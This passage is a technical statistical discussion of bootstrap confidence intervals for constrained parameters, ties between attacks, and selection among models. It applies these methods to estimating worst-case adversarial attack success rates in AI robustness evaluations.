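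In *Asymptotic coverage probabilities of bootstrap percentile confidence intervals for constrained parameters*, Wang, Marriott and Li (2017) study the parametric bootstrap, which draws new data from a fitted model instead of resampling the observations. In the example, it draws from a normal distribution with mean $\hat\theta$. Because $\hat\theta$ is never negative, the upper end of the interval is at least 1.96 standard errors above zero, so the interval cannot lie entirely below a true mean smaller than that. Its coverage is therefore 97.5% for true means up to 1.96 standard errors from the edge and 95% beyond that. Wang and colleagues prove that the same pattern holds in large samples for a family of distributions that includes the Poisson and the binomial.

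The basic interval did better than the percentile interval for tied attacks but does much worse near this edge. The table follows from the formulas above, with a nominal level of 95%.

| True mean, in standard errors above zero | Percentile, resampled data | Percentile, fitted model | Basic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 97.5% | 57% |
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% | 67% |
| 2 | 95% | 95% | 82% |
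| 4 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

When the sample mean is negative, the basic interval's upper end is zero, so the interval misses any positive mean. When the sample mean is only slightly positive, the upper end is just twice the estimate. One candidate for the maximum here is the constant zero, which has no sampling error, whereas tied attacks all have some. Reflecting the percentiles around zero leaves no allowance for error.

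*Is the Linear Threshold Good Enough?* (2026) reports a similar gap in a simulation of a different problem, where the estimand cannot exceed $\log 2$. Near that limit, with 500 observations, percentile intervals covered the truth 94.8% of the time and basic intervals 73.4%. The paper rightly presents this as evidence about its own setting, not as proof that the bootstrap is valid at a boundary.

Percentile intervals may no longer reach their nominal coverage when the constraint links two estimates. For example, a developer might assume that a strict filter never has a higher risk than a lenient one, and average the two measured risks whenever they come out in the wrong order. Wang and colleagues find that, under this kind of constraint, the percentile interval's coverage can be either above or below the nominal level. The averaged estimate combines the errors of both samples, so it is no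 longer a simple transformation of one mean. Bootstrapping the two measured risks separately, without imposing the order, avoids the problem but is somewhat less precise.

### The two-loss example with a limited setting

The same kink appears in min-max risk. In the earlier example with losses $-g$ and $g$, sampling errors $e_1$ and $e_2$ changed the optimal value by their average. If $g$ can range only from 0 to 1, instead of from −1 to 1, the best setting is still 0, but it now lies at the edge of the range.

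If $e_1$ is larger than $e_2$, the two measured losses cross at $g=(e_1-e_2)/2$, which is positive. The developer can move there, and the optimal value is again the average of the errors. If $e_2$ is larger, the curves cross at a negative setting, which is out of range. The developer has to stay at $g=0$, where the larger loss is $e_2$. The two cases combine into

$$V=\max\Big(e_2,\ \frac{e_1+e_2}{2}\Big)=\frac{e_1+e_2}{2}+\max\Big(0,\ \frac{e_2-e_1}{2}\Big).$$

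The last term has the same form as the non-negative mean, with half the difference between the errors in place of $\bar X$. This term makes the derivative non-linear and the limit non-Gaussian, so the naive bootstrap is inconsistent.

It also biases the estimate upwards. If $\sqrt n\,e_1$ and $\sqrt n\,e_2$ are independent standard normal variables, the average of the last term is

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\pi n}}\approx\frac{0.28}{\sqrt n}.$$

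The developer can offset an error in one direction by changing the setting but can do nothing about an error in the other.

The change comes from the Lagrange multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, which are the weights on the two losses. When the optimum was inside the range of $g$, both weights had to equal one half. At the lower edge, the developer can only raise $g$, so the weights need only satisfy $-\lambda_1+\lambda_2\ge0$, which allows any $\lambda_2$ from one half to one. The derivative is the largest value of $\lambda_1e_1+\lambda_2e_2$ over these weights. Since this expression is linear in the weights, its largest value occurs either when both weights are one half or when all the weight is on the second loss. The values in these two cases are the two terms in the formula for $V$.

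The bootstrap's estimate of precision now depends on which sample happens to be drawn. The true standard deviation of the scaled error is 0.82. The bootstrap gives about 0.71 if $e_1$ happens to be well above $e_2$, because almost every redraw then has a crossing inside the range. It gives about 1.00 if $e_2$ is well above $e_1$, because almost every redraw then stays at the edge.

The error goes in the same direction as for tied attacks. The 95% percentile upper bound is safe because the redrawn optimum is never below the redrawn second loss at $g=0$. The lower bound is too high too often, covering the true value in about 89% of large samples instead of 95%.

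Mixing two versions of a model gives a practical example. Suppose attack methods P and Q each break 35% of inputs on version 1, while on version 2 P breaks 50% and Q breaks 20%. If the developer sends a share $w$ of requests to version 1, the risks are

$$r_P(w)=0.50-0.15w,\qquad r_Q(w)=0.20+0.15w.$$

P is the stronger method for every $w$ below 1, so the developer does best by setting $w=1$, which leaves version 2 unused. But if Q's measured rate on version 1 happens to exceed P's, adding some of version 2 will seem to help. If P's measured rate is higher, the estimated optimum stays at $w=1$, and the reported risk is that rate.

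With 1,000 inputs, if P and Q differ in outcome on 10% of them against version 1, the reported risk is on average 0.2 percentage points too high. Without version 2, the reported figure would be the larger of two tied success rates and would be 0.4 points too high on average, so being able to adjust $w$ in one direction removes half of the bias. If the curves crossed well inside the range, there would be no bias at this level of approximation.

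This failure occurs only when the curves cross almost exactly at the edge. Suppose $g$ in the two-loss example has to be at least $c$ instead of at least 0. If $c$ is clearly negative, the optimum is inside the range. If $c$ is clearly positive, the second loss alone determines the worst case, and the optimal value has the same error as a plain average. The bootstrap is consistent in both cases. It fails only when $c$ is within roughly the sampling error of 0, just as it fails when two attacks are nearly tied.

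### Which edges matter in robustness work

The bootstrap can therefore fail when the best defence setting is at its limit, but it often works. Suppose the strictest permitted filter lets through 12% of one attack and 7% of another, and both risks rise clearly as the filter is relaxed. In almost every redraw, the worst-case risk is then lowest at the strictest setting, where it equals the first attack's success rate, an ordinary proportion. The derivative is the error in that one rate. The bootstrap works here because there is a single best setting with a single strongest attack.

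An interval for the best setting fails more easily than an interval for the risk it achieves. In the mixture of two versions, the estimated best share is exactly 1 in half of all samples, just as the estimate of the non-negative mean is exactly zero in half. A developer who wants to report a range of plausible settings needs a method designed for optima at the edge of the range, even if the bound on the risk is valid.

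A perturbation at the edge of its allowed set does not cause this problem. Many attacks on image classifiers end with every pixel shifted by the full 8 steps out of 255. For a linear classifier, this is always an optimal attack, because raising the pixels with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, each by the full amount, changes the score as much as possible. The attack is optimized separately for each input, so the bootstrap still resamples zeros and ones that record whether each attack succeeded. If the attacker must choose one perturbation for all inputs, an optimum at the end of the range is still not a problem by itself. For example, if the worst rotation is 30 degrees, the largest allowed, the maximum has a kink only if another rotation ties with it.

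A failure rate of zero is also at the edge of its range, since a probability cannot be negative, but it causes difficulty for a different reason. With the non-negative mean, the observations vary even when the true mean is zero, and the kink distorts that variation. If an attack never succeeds, there is no variation to resample. Because the causes differ, the exact binomial bound for a test with no failures does not help when the best setting is at the edge.

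### Bootstraps and tests designed for edges

*Inference under random limit bootstrap measures* attributes the problem to redraws that poorly reproduce the true value's position relative to the edge. In the non-negative mean example, the true mean is exactly at the edge, but the redraws come from a distribution whose mean is usually some distance above or below it. Several remedies correct this mismatch in position.

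The restricted bootstrap tests whether a parameter is at the edge of its range, and draws new samples as if it were. Cavaliere, Nielsen and Rahbek (2016), in *On the Consistency of Bootstrap Testing for a Parameter on the Boundary*, apply it to a mean that cannot be negative. They shift the data to have an average of zero, resample from the shifted data, and compute $n(\hat\theta^*)^2$ for each new sample. The limiting distribution of this statistic is that of $\max(0,Z)^2$ whatever the true mean is, which gives a 5% critical value of $1.645^2=2.71$. If the true mean is positive, $n\hat\theta^2$ grows with the sample size while the critical value stays near 2.71, so the test eventually detects the difference.

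Cavaliere and colleagues also prove consistency for a test, used in finance, of whether the size of past shocks affects volatility. In their simulations, that test performs well with as few as 50 observations. A developer might want to test in the same way whether adding version 2 would lower the worst-case risk, but neither proof covers a min-max problem. The method is also narrower than an interval, since it tests only one value of the parameter.

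A shrinking bootstrap moves any estimate close to the edge onto the edge before redrawing, so the evaluator does not have to decide in advance whether the parameter is at its edge. With 1,000 observations, the rule might be to replace every estimated mean below $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}=0.083$, or 2.6 standard errors, with zero. This threshold falls more slowly than the sampling error, so as the sample grows, the rule almost always moves the estimate to zero if the true mean is zero, and almost never does if the true mean is fixed and positive. The redrawn errors therefore have the correct limiting distribution in both cases. But the rule will usually also move the estimate to zero when the true mean is one standard error above zero. The redrawn errors then follow $\max(0,Z)$, when the correct distribution is $\max(-1,Z)$. Drawing fewer than $n$ observations, one of the remedies that Andrews proposed,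 has a similar weakness near the edge.

An evaluator can also check for an edge problem before trusting the bootstrap. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* (Cavaliere, Fanelli and Georgiev, 2025) compares the distribution of the redrawn values with the normal curve that standard theory predicts. A large gap suggests that one of the theory's assumptions has failed. For the non-negative mean with a parametric bootstrap, the largest vertical distance between the two cumulative distribution curves is $\Phi(-\sqrt n\,\hat\theta)$. This distance is 0.50 if the estimate is zero, 0.16 if it is one standard error above zero, and 0.02 if it is two standard errors above. The test easily detects an estimate at the edge, but detecting the gap at two standard errors would take several thousand redraws.

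The number of redraws matters because the bootstrap distribution is never exactly normal in a finite sample, even when standard theory holds, and with enough redraws the test would detect this harmless discrepancy. In simulations of a regression problem with 200 observations, increasing the number of redraws from 14 to 200 raised the false alarm rate from 5.2% to 10.4%, against a nominal rate of 5%. It also raised the share of samples in which the test detected a real failure of the theory from 37.4% to 93.4%.

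When the theory holds, using few redraws makes the outcome of the check almost independent of the data, so an evaluator who passes can use the ordinary interval without further correction. But two evaluators with the same data can reach different verdicts because their redraws differ. *Bootstrap Diagnostic Tests* suggests repeating the check many times and seeing whether clearly more than 5% of the runs raise an alarm. In the two-loss example, though, the redraws also look nearly normal if the measured crossing falls, by chance, well inside or well outside the range, so a pass does not rule out a best setting at the edge.

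Fry (2026), in *Uniformly Valid Inference Under Interactive and High-Dimensional Constraints*, avoids the edge by undoing its effect on the estimate. The method starts from the estimate that respects the limits and takes one step towards the minimum of the loss, ignoring the limits:

$$\tilde\theta=\hat\theta-\frac{\hat Q'(\hat\theta)}{\hat Q''(\hat\theta)},$$

where $\hat Q$ is the loss measured on the sample. For the non-negative mean, a suitable loss is $\tfrac12(\theta-\bar X)^2$. Its slope at $\hat\theta$ is $\hat\theta-\bar X$ and its second derivative is 1, so the step leads straight back to $\bar X$, even when that is negative. The result has an ordinary normal distribution wherever the true mean lies. Fry proves that tests based on this estimate are valid uniformly, at the edge, near it and far from it, provided that the first estimate is accurate enough.

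Fry's theory also allows constraints that interact. For example, when a developer mixes three or more versions of a model, their shares cannot be negative and must add up to one. According to Fry, a bootstrap that Cavaliere and colleagues proposed in 2022 does not cover such constraints, because it requires separate limits for each parameter near an edge. Fry's method suits a smooth loss, such as the average damage from one attack. It does not apply directly to the larger of two risk curves, which has no single slope where they cross.

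Lee, Bhattacharya and Subba Rao (2026), in *Statistical inference for boundary constrained parameters*, show that an edge also affects settings that have no limits themselves. Suppose a defence has a setting $a$ that cannot be negative and a setting $b$ that can take any value. Let $\tilde a$ and $\tilde b$ be the values that would minimise the measured loss if there were no limits. If $\tilde a$ is negative, the developer has to use $a=0$, and the best choice of $b$ shifts to

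$$\hat b=\tilde b+\frac{W_{ab}}{W_{bb}}\,\tilde a,$$

where $W$ holds the second derivatives of the expected loss. If the ratio is 0.5 and $\tilde a=-0.02$, $\hat b$ ends up 0.01 below $\tilde b$. The shift occurs only when $\tilde a$ is negative, so it makes the distribution of $\hat b$ lopsided. For a true $a$ at or near zero, Lee and colleagues find that the limiting distribution of the estimates is a mixture of spikes at the edge and truncated skew-normal curves, a lopsided relative of the normal curve. They propose simulating critical values for likelihood-ratio tests from this mixture. An evaluator who leaves $a$ out of the analysis and bootstraps $b$ alone could therefore still get a misleading interval.

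Estimates can fall at the edge of their range in applied work. In an analysis of discrimination reports, *Compound Estimation for Binomials* (2025) estimated a weight exactly at the limit of its range. It computed a confidence set using Li's bootstrap, which is uniformly valid under general conditions.

### Coefficients that are exactly zero

Adversarial training can also produce estimates that pile up at a single value, even when no parameter is near a limit. Xie and Huo (2024), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, study regression models whose prediction depends on a weighted sum of the inputs. The attacker may change each input variable by at most $\delta$. For small $\delta$, the average worst-case loss is approximately

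$$\mathbb E_n\big[L(\langle X,\beta\rangle,Y)\big]+\delta\,\|\beta\|_1\,\mathbb E_n\big[|L'(\langle X,\beta\rangle,Y)|\big].$$

Here $\mathbb E_n$ is the average over the training data, $L'$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the prediction, and $\|\beta\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The formula replaces the attacker's maximum with a penalty that has a kink wherever a coefficient is zero.

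This kink holds some estimated coefficients at exactly zero. Take a linear regression with normal noise and uncorrelated inputs, each with variance 1, and let the attacker's limit be $\delta=\eta/\sqrt n$. Suppose one coefficient is truly zero. Write $G$ for the sampling error that pulls on it, which is normal with the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the noise. By Xie and Huo's limit theorem, the scaled estimate minimises

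$$-Gu+\tfrac12u^2+\eta\,r\,|u|,\qquad r=\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80\,\sigma.$$

The minimum is at $u=0$ whenever $|G|\le\eta r$. With $\eta=1$, this happens in about 58% of large samples.

The non-negative mean also produces estimates of exactly zero, but only from samples whose error would push the estimate past the limit. Without the limit, the estimate would be an ordinary average. In the penalised problem, the true coefficient lies inside its range, as Xie and Huo assume, and small errors in both directions give an estimate of zero. Widening the range would change nothing because the kink is in the loss. Fry's step would not remove it either, since the penalised loss has no derivative at zero.

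The spike at zero depends on the attacker's limit shrinking at the same rate as the sampling error. If the limit shrinks faster, the estimates are asymptotically normal as usual, and if it shrinks more slowly, the bias from the penalty outweighs the sampling error. In practice, evaluators choose limits such as 8/255 without regard to sample size, so the theory is most informative when the limit happens to be about as small as the sampling error. The type of limit also matters, since Xie and Huo find no spike at zero when the limit is on, for example, the Euclidean length of the change.

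Xie and Huo do not analyse the bootstrap, but a naive bootstrap of such a coefficient would be unreliable because the estimate does not vary linearly with sampling error. Researchers should therefore be cautious about using the bootstrap to claim that a robust model ignores some input variable. The problem does not affect estimates of the finished model's adversarial risk on fresh test inputs, because the model's coefficients are then fixed.

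## Intervals that stay valid under ties and selection

To bound the strongest attack's risk from above, an evaluator can compute a separate 95% upper bound for each attack and report the largest, without knowing whether any attacks tie. In the invented data, the largest bound is 48.1%, for attacks B and C.

### The largest of the separate bounds

Let $\theta_k$ be the true success rate of attack $k$ and $U_k$ its upper bound, so that $\Pr(\theta_k\le U_k)\ge0.95$ for each attack. Let $k^*$ be an attack with the highest true rate, chosen arbitrarily if several tie. The evaluator does not know which attack this is, but its identity is a fixed fact about the population and does not depend on the sample. Its bound therefore holds at least 95% of the time, and whenever it does,

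$$\max_k\theta_k=\theta_{k^*}\le U_{k^*}\le\max_k U_k.$$

The proof needs only one of the bounds to hold, so it requires no correction for the number of attacks. It also makes no assumption about how much the attacks overlap. With Clopper–Pearson bounds, the guarantee is exact for independent inputs at any sample size, even if some attacks never succeed.

If the separate bounds are bootstrap percentile bounds, the largest is also never higher than the naive bootstrap's bound, which is about 48.3% in the invented data. The two bounds differ only slightly because B and C overlap so much.

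Choosing among models does require a correction. With $M$ models, let $V_m$ be the largest of the attack bounds for model $m$, each now computed at level $1-0.05/M$. The chance that $V_m$ falls below that model's worst-case risk $R(m)$ is at most $0.05/M$, so the chance that this happens for any of the models is at most 5%. Otherwise, for the selected model $\hat m$,

$$V_{\hat m}\ \ge\ R(\hat m)\ \ge\ \min_m R(m).$$

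The bound covers both the selected model's risk and the min-max risk, whatever selection rule the evaluator used and even when models tie. Without the correction, the coverage of the lowest bound could fall to $0.95^4$, or about 81%, for four equally risky models with independent outcomes.

The Bonferroni correction raises the upper bound only slightly. If the lowest worst-case rate is 45.5% on 1,000 inputs, the bound is 49.2% with five models, 49.6% with ten and 50.7% with a hundred. Small samples raise the bound more. In the planted-text benchmark of Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, the rough min-max figure was 13.8% over five models and about 90 cases, but the corrected upper bound is at least 24%.

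The ordinary 95% upper bound on the risk of any one setting chosen in advance, which can be done using earlier data, is also a 95% upper bound on the lowest achievable risk. This bound is useful when a developer adjusts a filter continuously, because there are then infinitely many possible models and 0.05 can't be divided by their number.

For lower bounds, the correction depends on the number of attacks. The largest of the separate lower bounds can be too high if any one of them is, so each of the $K$ attacks' bounds needs level $1-0.05/K$. With four attacks, the invented data give a lower bound of 42.0%, compared with 42.9% for a researcher who had named B in advance. The number of models requires no correction. The smallest of the models' lower bounds is a valid lower bound on both the min-max risk and the selected model's risk whenever the best model's own bound is valid.

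Fang and Santos note that methods of this kind, which project bounds on the separate rates onto the quantity of interest, need almost no assumptions but can be quite conservative. Sharper methods use the data to identify which attacks could plausibly be the strongest.

### Bootstrapping only the near-maximal attacks

The naive bootstrap fails at a tie because it poorly estimates the directional derivative of the maximum. Fang and Santos still bootstrap the individual success rates but estimate the derivative separately. If two means differ by less than a threshold, their method treats both as maximal. Applying the same rule to a list of attacks gives the following steps.

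1. Find the highest measured rate and keep every attack within a distance $\kappa_n$ of it.
2. Redraw whole rows of the table with replacement. For each attack kept, subtract its original rate from its redrawn rate.
3. Record the largest of these differences.
4. Repeat 10,000 times, and let $c_{0.05}$ and $c_{0.95}$ be the 5th and 95th percentiles of the recorded values.
5. Subtract $c_{0.95}$ from the highest measured rate for a 95% lower bound, and $c_{0.05}$ for a 95% upper bound.

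The threshold has to fall to zero more slowly than the sampling error, as in the shrinking bootstrap for edges. Tied attacks then almost always stay in the set, and attacks with a fixed gap from the worst attack eventually drop out.

In its simulations of this method, *Valuing Winners* uses a threshold of $\sqrt{\ln n}$ standard errors of the difference, which is 2.6 for 1,000 inputs. Under this rule, B and C stay in and D drops out. Whether A stays in depends on its overlap with B. If A drops out, the lower bound is 42.7% and the upper bound is 47.8%, both slightly tighter than the bounds from separate intervals.

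The upper bound is less secure than it looks. Suppose B leads its rivals by a few standard errors, but the threshold still treats all $K$ attacks as tied. The estimate's error is then almost entirely B's own error, whereas the bootstrap records the largest of $K$ errors. Its 5th percentile is too high, so the upper bound is too low. For independent attacks, coverage can fall towards

$$1-0.05^{1/K},$$

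which is 78% for two attacks and 53% for four. For two attacks that overlap as much as B and C, it would be about 93%.

The lower bound does not have this problem, because treating a weaker attack as tied can only lower it. Fang and Santos prove a more general result for tests of whether a quantity exceeds a given value. Their tests keep the intended error rate under population shifts too small to detect reliably, provided the derivative is subadditive, meaning its value for two disturbances together is at most the sum of its values for each. The derivative of a maximum is subadditive. For a minimum over models, the inequality is reversed, so the upper bound is the safe one. A min-max combines both and generally has neither property, so an evaluator cannot rely on either bound near a tie.

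### Numerical derivatives

A list of near-maximal attacks is awkward to construct when the evaluator also minimises over models or settings. Hong and Li (2018), in *The numerical delta method*, avoid the list by estimating the derivative numerically. If $\phi$ is the function of interest, such as the maximum or the whole min-max, each redraw contributes

$$\frac{\phi\big(\hat\theta+\varepsilon_n\sqrt n(\hat\theta^*-\hat\theta)\big)-\phi(\hat\theta)}{\varepsilon_n}.$$

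The step size $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks to zero more slowly than $1/\sqrt n$. Setting it equal to $1/\sqrt n$ would bring back the naive bootstrap.

With 1,000 inputs and a step of 0.1, the evaluator multiplies every redrawn error by 3.16, adds it to the measured rate, recomputes the maximum, and divides the change by 3.16. For a maximum, this amounts to dividing every gap between attacks by 3.16 and leaving the errors unchanged. A trails B by 1.5 points, which counts as 0.47 points, so A influences the result and the evaluator does not have to decide whether the two are tied. Dividing by 3.16 instead of by the step puts the recorded values on the scale of the success rates, so the evaluator can subtract their percentiles from the estimate as before.

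Hong and Li show that suitable step sizes make the method consistent whenever the function is directionally differentiable. They also prove that inference is uniformly valid, so its accuracy does not depend on the unknown gaps, for certain convex functions whose changes are at most a constant times the change in their inputs. The maximum is one of these functions. Because of convexity, a larger step can only increase the recorded values, which lowers the lower bound and keeps it valid. The same increase makes the upper bound too low, so someone certifying a model should still prefer the largest of the separate upper bounds.

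### Smaller resamples

The $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap draws $m$ inputs from the original $n$ with replacement, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$, while subsampling draws them without replacement. In both cases, the evaluator multiplies the difference between the small-sample and full-sample maximums by $\sqrt{m/n}$, because small samples vary more.

The small samples help because each draw adds much more error than the full sample already has. Two tied attacks may differ by one standard error in the full sample of 1,000 inputs, but the same difference is only about a third of a standard error in a sample of 100, so the draws reproduce the tie fairly well. The method is consistent whether or not there is a tie, provided that $m$ grows without limit while $m/n$ shrinks to zero.

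Donald Andrews and Patrik Guggenberger objected in 2010 that such methods can fail when the true value is near a kink but not at it. Smaller samples shrink real gaps between attacks, as well as spurious ones, relative to the sampling error. A true gap of 3.1 points is two standard errors of one success rate with 1,000 inputs, but only 0.6 with 100. The small samples therefore behave almost as if the attacks were tied, although the stronger one usually leads in the full sample. This causes the same error as a threshold that keeps too many attacks, and coverage of the upper bound can again fall towards $1-0.05^{1/K}$.

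A subsample of 100 from 1,000 inputs shrinks gaps by the same factor as a numerical derivative with a step of 0.1, but the numerical derivative has the advantage that every redraw uses all 1,000 inputs. Wei, Zhou and colleagues warn in *Inference on the Best Policies with Many Covariates* (2022) that noise from small subsamples can make subsampling perform very poorly in practice. In *The numerical bootstrap* (2020), Hong and Li developed a related method for a wider range of problems, including estimators under constraints, and compared its approximation error with those of both small-sample methods.

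The choice of $m$ also matters, and theory offers little guidance. *Valuing Winners* simulated experiments with two treatments and 20 to 100 participants, and used the $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap to correct the upward bias in the better treatment's average. With $m=n^{0.45}$, only seven draws for 100 participants, the corrected estimate was too low near ties.

### The multiplier bootstrap

Near-ties cause trouble because the error in the largest rate depends on gaps that the evaluator cannot measure precisely. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2012), in *Gaussian Approximations and Multiplier Bootstrap for Maxima of Sums*, study a different quantity, the largest of the errors themselves:

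$$T=\max_k\sqrt n\,(\hat\theta_k-\theta_k).$$

Subtracting each attack's own true rate removes the gaps between those rates. The distribution of $T$ then depends approximately only on the variances and correlations of the errors, not on which attack is strongest. Both can be estimated from the data, so there is no need to estimate a derivative.

Their Gaussian multiplier bootstrap approximates this distribution without drawing inputs.

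1. Subtract each attack's average from its column, so that every column averages zero.
2. Draw a standard normal number for each input and multiply the input's whole row by it.
3. Average each column and record the largest average.
4. Repeat 10,000 times and take the 95th percentile, $c$.

With about 95% probability, no measured rate exceeds its true rate by more than $c$. The highest measured rate minus $c$ is then a lower bound on strongest-attack risk, even if the attacks tie or nearly tie. In the invented data, $c$ is about 3.1 points and the bound is about 42.4%. This is higher than the 42.0% from separate bounds because the method accounts for the overlap between attacks.

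The advantage grows with the number of similar attacks. For a hundred variants of one jailbreak template, all with success rates near 45.5% and each pair correlated as strongly as B and C, the margin would be about 3.6 points, compared with 5.2 points when the evaluator corrects for a hundred separate attacks. The method also gives upper bounds, because the multipliers are symmetric around zero. If the evaluator tests several models on the same inputs, they can give each combination of model and attack its own column and add $c$ to all the rates. This bounds every model's worst-case risk at once, including the selected model's. For a single model, the bound would be 48.6%, which is looser than the uncorrected 48.1%.

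The method can work even with more attacks than inputs, where the usual central limit theorem for a fixed list of averages no longer applies. The proof approximates only the distribution of the maximum. Chernozhukov and colleagues first replace the maximum of $p$ numbers with a smooth function,

$$F_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log\sum_{k=1}^p e^{\beta z_k},$$

which exceeds the maximum by at most $\log(p)/\beta$. They then show that the expected value of a smooth function of $F_\beta$ hardly changes when normal variables with the same variances and correlations replace the data. Finally, they use the fact that the maximum of normal variables with variances bounded away from zero cannot concentrate in a very narrow range, so a small error in the value of the maximum causes only a small error in its probabilities. The multipliers supply normal variables with the *estimated* variances and correlations.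 The accuracy of that step depends on the largest error in any one of these estimates, which can be small even when $p$ is much larger than $n$.

For success-or-failure outcomes, the main conditions are that the inputs are independent, that each attack's outcome has a variance bounded away from zero, and that $(\log p)^7/n$ shrinks to zero. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Central Limit Theorem and Bootstrap Approximations in High Dimensions*, weaken the last condition. For bounded outcomes, they show that the error in the nominal 5% level is at most a constant times

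$$\left(\frac{\log^5(pn)}{n}\right)^{1/4}.$$

Ordinary resampling of inputs satisfies the same bound if the evaluator subtracts each attack's original rate from its resampled rate before taking the maximum. The difference from the naive bootstrap is therefore this centring rather than the use of multipliers.

The bound gives no assurance at ordinary sample sizes. With four attacks and 1,000 inputs, the expression equals 2.5 before multiplying by the unknown constant, but two probabilities can differ by at most 1. The bound depends on the number of attacks only through its logarithm. The evidence for practical accuracy comes from simulations. In a small study by Chernozhukov and colleagues, all the versions they tested performed well.

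An attack that almost never succeeds has a variance near zero, which violates the condition on variances. *A Scale-Free Density Bound for Gaussian Maxima* (Vijaykumar, 2026) largely removes this problem by showing that the approximation holds for nominal error levels below one third, including the usual 5%, if at least one attack has a variance bounded away from zero. Attacks whose outcomes hardly vary seldom produce the largest errors, so they have little effect on the upper percentiles.

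### Sample splitting

An evaluator can also keep selection from affecting the bound by choosing a model on one half of the inputs and bounding its risk on the other half. The second half plays no part in the choice, so the largest of the selected model's separate 95% bounds needs no correction. This bound covers the selected model's risk and, as before, the min-max risk.

Halving the sample multiplies the margin by $\sqrt2$. At a rate of 45.5%, the margin grows from 2.6 to 3.7 points, which is almost the same as the corrected margin for five models on the full sample. With more than five models, splitting gives a smaller margin than the correction does, but its bound is not always lower. If ten models are tied and have independent outcomes, the lowest estimate on the full sample averages 2.4 points below the true rate. The corrected bound averages 1.7 points above the true rate, compared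 with 3.7 points for splitting.

Splitting can also raise the chance of picking the worse model. In the earlier example of two models with true risks of 45% and 46%, using only half of the inputs for selection increases it from 33% to 38%. Cross-fitting repeats the procedure with the halves swapped and averages the two estimates, which recovers some precision. But the two halves may select different models, and the average then doesn't estimate the risk of either one.

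In the *Valuing Winners* simulations, sample splitting came close to 95% coverage when the treatments tied, while cross-fitting sometimes fell short in small samples. With binary outcomes, splitting also fell short in small samples, probably because its interval relied on a normal approximation. Clopper–Pearson bounds on the second half of the data would avoid this.

### Corrections for the winner's curse

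The winner's curse is that the candidate that looks best tends to be ahead partly by luck. Wei and colleagues showed this by simulating policies that had no effect. The estimated effects of the top-ranked policies were too high, and ordinary intervals covered the true effects less often as the number of policies grew. They propose a resampling correction that gives the right coverage in large samples, both for the policies that look best and for those that are best.

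*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) starts from the same idea as the separate bounds. If the intervals for all candidates are corrected for the number of candidates, they also cover the winner. The paper's zoom correction narrows the winner's interval by allocating less of the allowed error to candidates that are clearly worse. It applies directly to models compared by suite risk, which is an average for each model. The winner is then the model with the highest robust accuracy.

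The simplest version computes the corrected margin for the candidates still in the comparison and checks how far the worst of them trails the winner. If the gap is more than four times the margin, it removes that candidate, subtracts a small amount from the allowed error, and repeats. This gives the end of the interval that protects against the winner having been selected partly by luck. For the other end, a gap of twice the margin is enough to remove a candidate.

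Suppose ten models are each tested on 1,000 inputs and the best has a robust accuracy of 52%. The two-sided corrected margin is 4.4 points, compared with 3.1 for a single model. If four of the other models are close to the best and five trail it by 20 points, removing those five reduces the margin at the lower end to 4.1 points. If the five trailed by only 15 points, none would be removed. Removing models therefore helps most on leaderboards with many clearly inferior entries.

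Zrnic and Fithian prove that the interval covers the selected candidate's true value and, when the same error bound applies to every candidate, the true value of the best one. The method requires a valid error bound for each candidate but no assumption about how their errors depend on one another. Zrnic and Fithian also use it to list the models that could be the true best. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote between pairs of language-model answers, the 90% confidence list based on win rate contained six models, compared with nine under the ordinary correction.

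Conditional methods use the distribution of the winner's estimate among samples in which the same candidate wins. This distribution is a normal curve cut off at the runner-up's score. If the scores are close, many true values fit the data almost equally well and the interval can be enormous. A hybrid method by Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey limits the interval's length by first computing a wide interval that is valid for all candidates. In simulations with up to 1,000 candidates, Zrnic and Fithian found that the hybrid and zoom intervals were generally comparable in width, with the hybrid becoming more conservative as the number of candidates grew. The hybrid requires approximately normal errors and an estimate of their covariances.

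Those requirements can be a problem for attack success rates. With success-or-failure outcomes, *Valuing Winners* found that the hybrid fell short of 95% coverage in small samples, while its own method stayed near 95% in simulations. For each possible value of the larger mean, this method finds the reweighting of the data that produces that value with the least loss of likelihood, and rejects the value if the loss exceeds a cutoff. A preliminary check for a tie sets the cutoff. The proof covers only fixed gaps between the means, so near-ties remain a theoretical weakness.

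### PROSAC

Attacks have settings, such as the number and size of search steps, and a defender cannot control which ones an attacker uses. *PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model's risk stays below a limit for every setting in a finite list. Its estimand is the highest failure rate for any single setting, which makes it a form of strongest-attack risk. Unlike adversarial risk, it leaves out the model's ordinary errors, because it counts a failure only if the model was right before the attack.

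For each setting, the method computes a p-value for the hypothesis that the risk exceeds the limit, and then takes the largest:

$$p^*=\max_\lambda p(\lambda).$$

The evaluator declares the model safe only if $p^*$ is at most 5%. If the risk exceeds the limit at some setting, that setting passes by mistake at most 5% of the time, so all the settings pass together at most 5% of the time. This test is equivalent to checking whether the largest of the separate upper bounds is within the limit, and neither method needs a correction for the number of settings.

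Feng and colleagues use a limit of 10% and 1,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Their p-value combines two general inequalities,

$$p(\lambda)=\min\Big\{e^{-n h(\hat R_\lambda,\,\alpha)},\ e\cdot\Pr\big(\mathrm{Bin}(n,\alpha)\le\lceil n\hat R_\lambda\rceil\big)\Big\},$$

where $\alpha$ is the limit, $\hat R_\lambda$ the measured rate, and $h(a,b)=a\log\frac ab+(1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}$. A setting passes with at most 80 successful attacks. An exact binomial test would allow 84, so the general formula costs a little power for outcomes that are simply success or failure.

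The guarantee assumes that the images are independent draws from the population of interest and played no part in training. It covers only the listed settings of one type of attack, with a fixed limit on the perturbation, and assumes that the attacker uses the same setting on every image. An attacker who picks the best setting for each image would achieve the suite risk over all the settings, which may be higher than the risk under any single setting.

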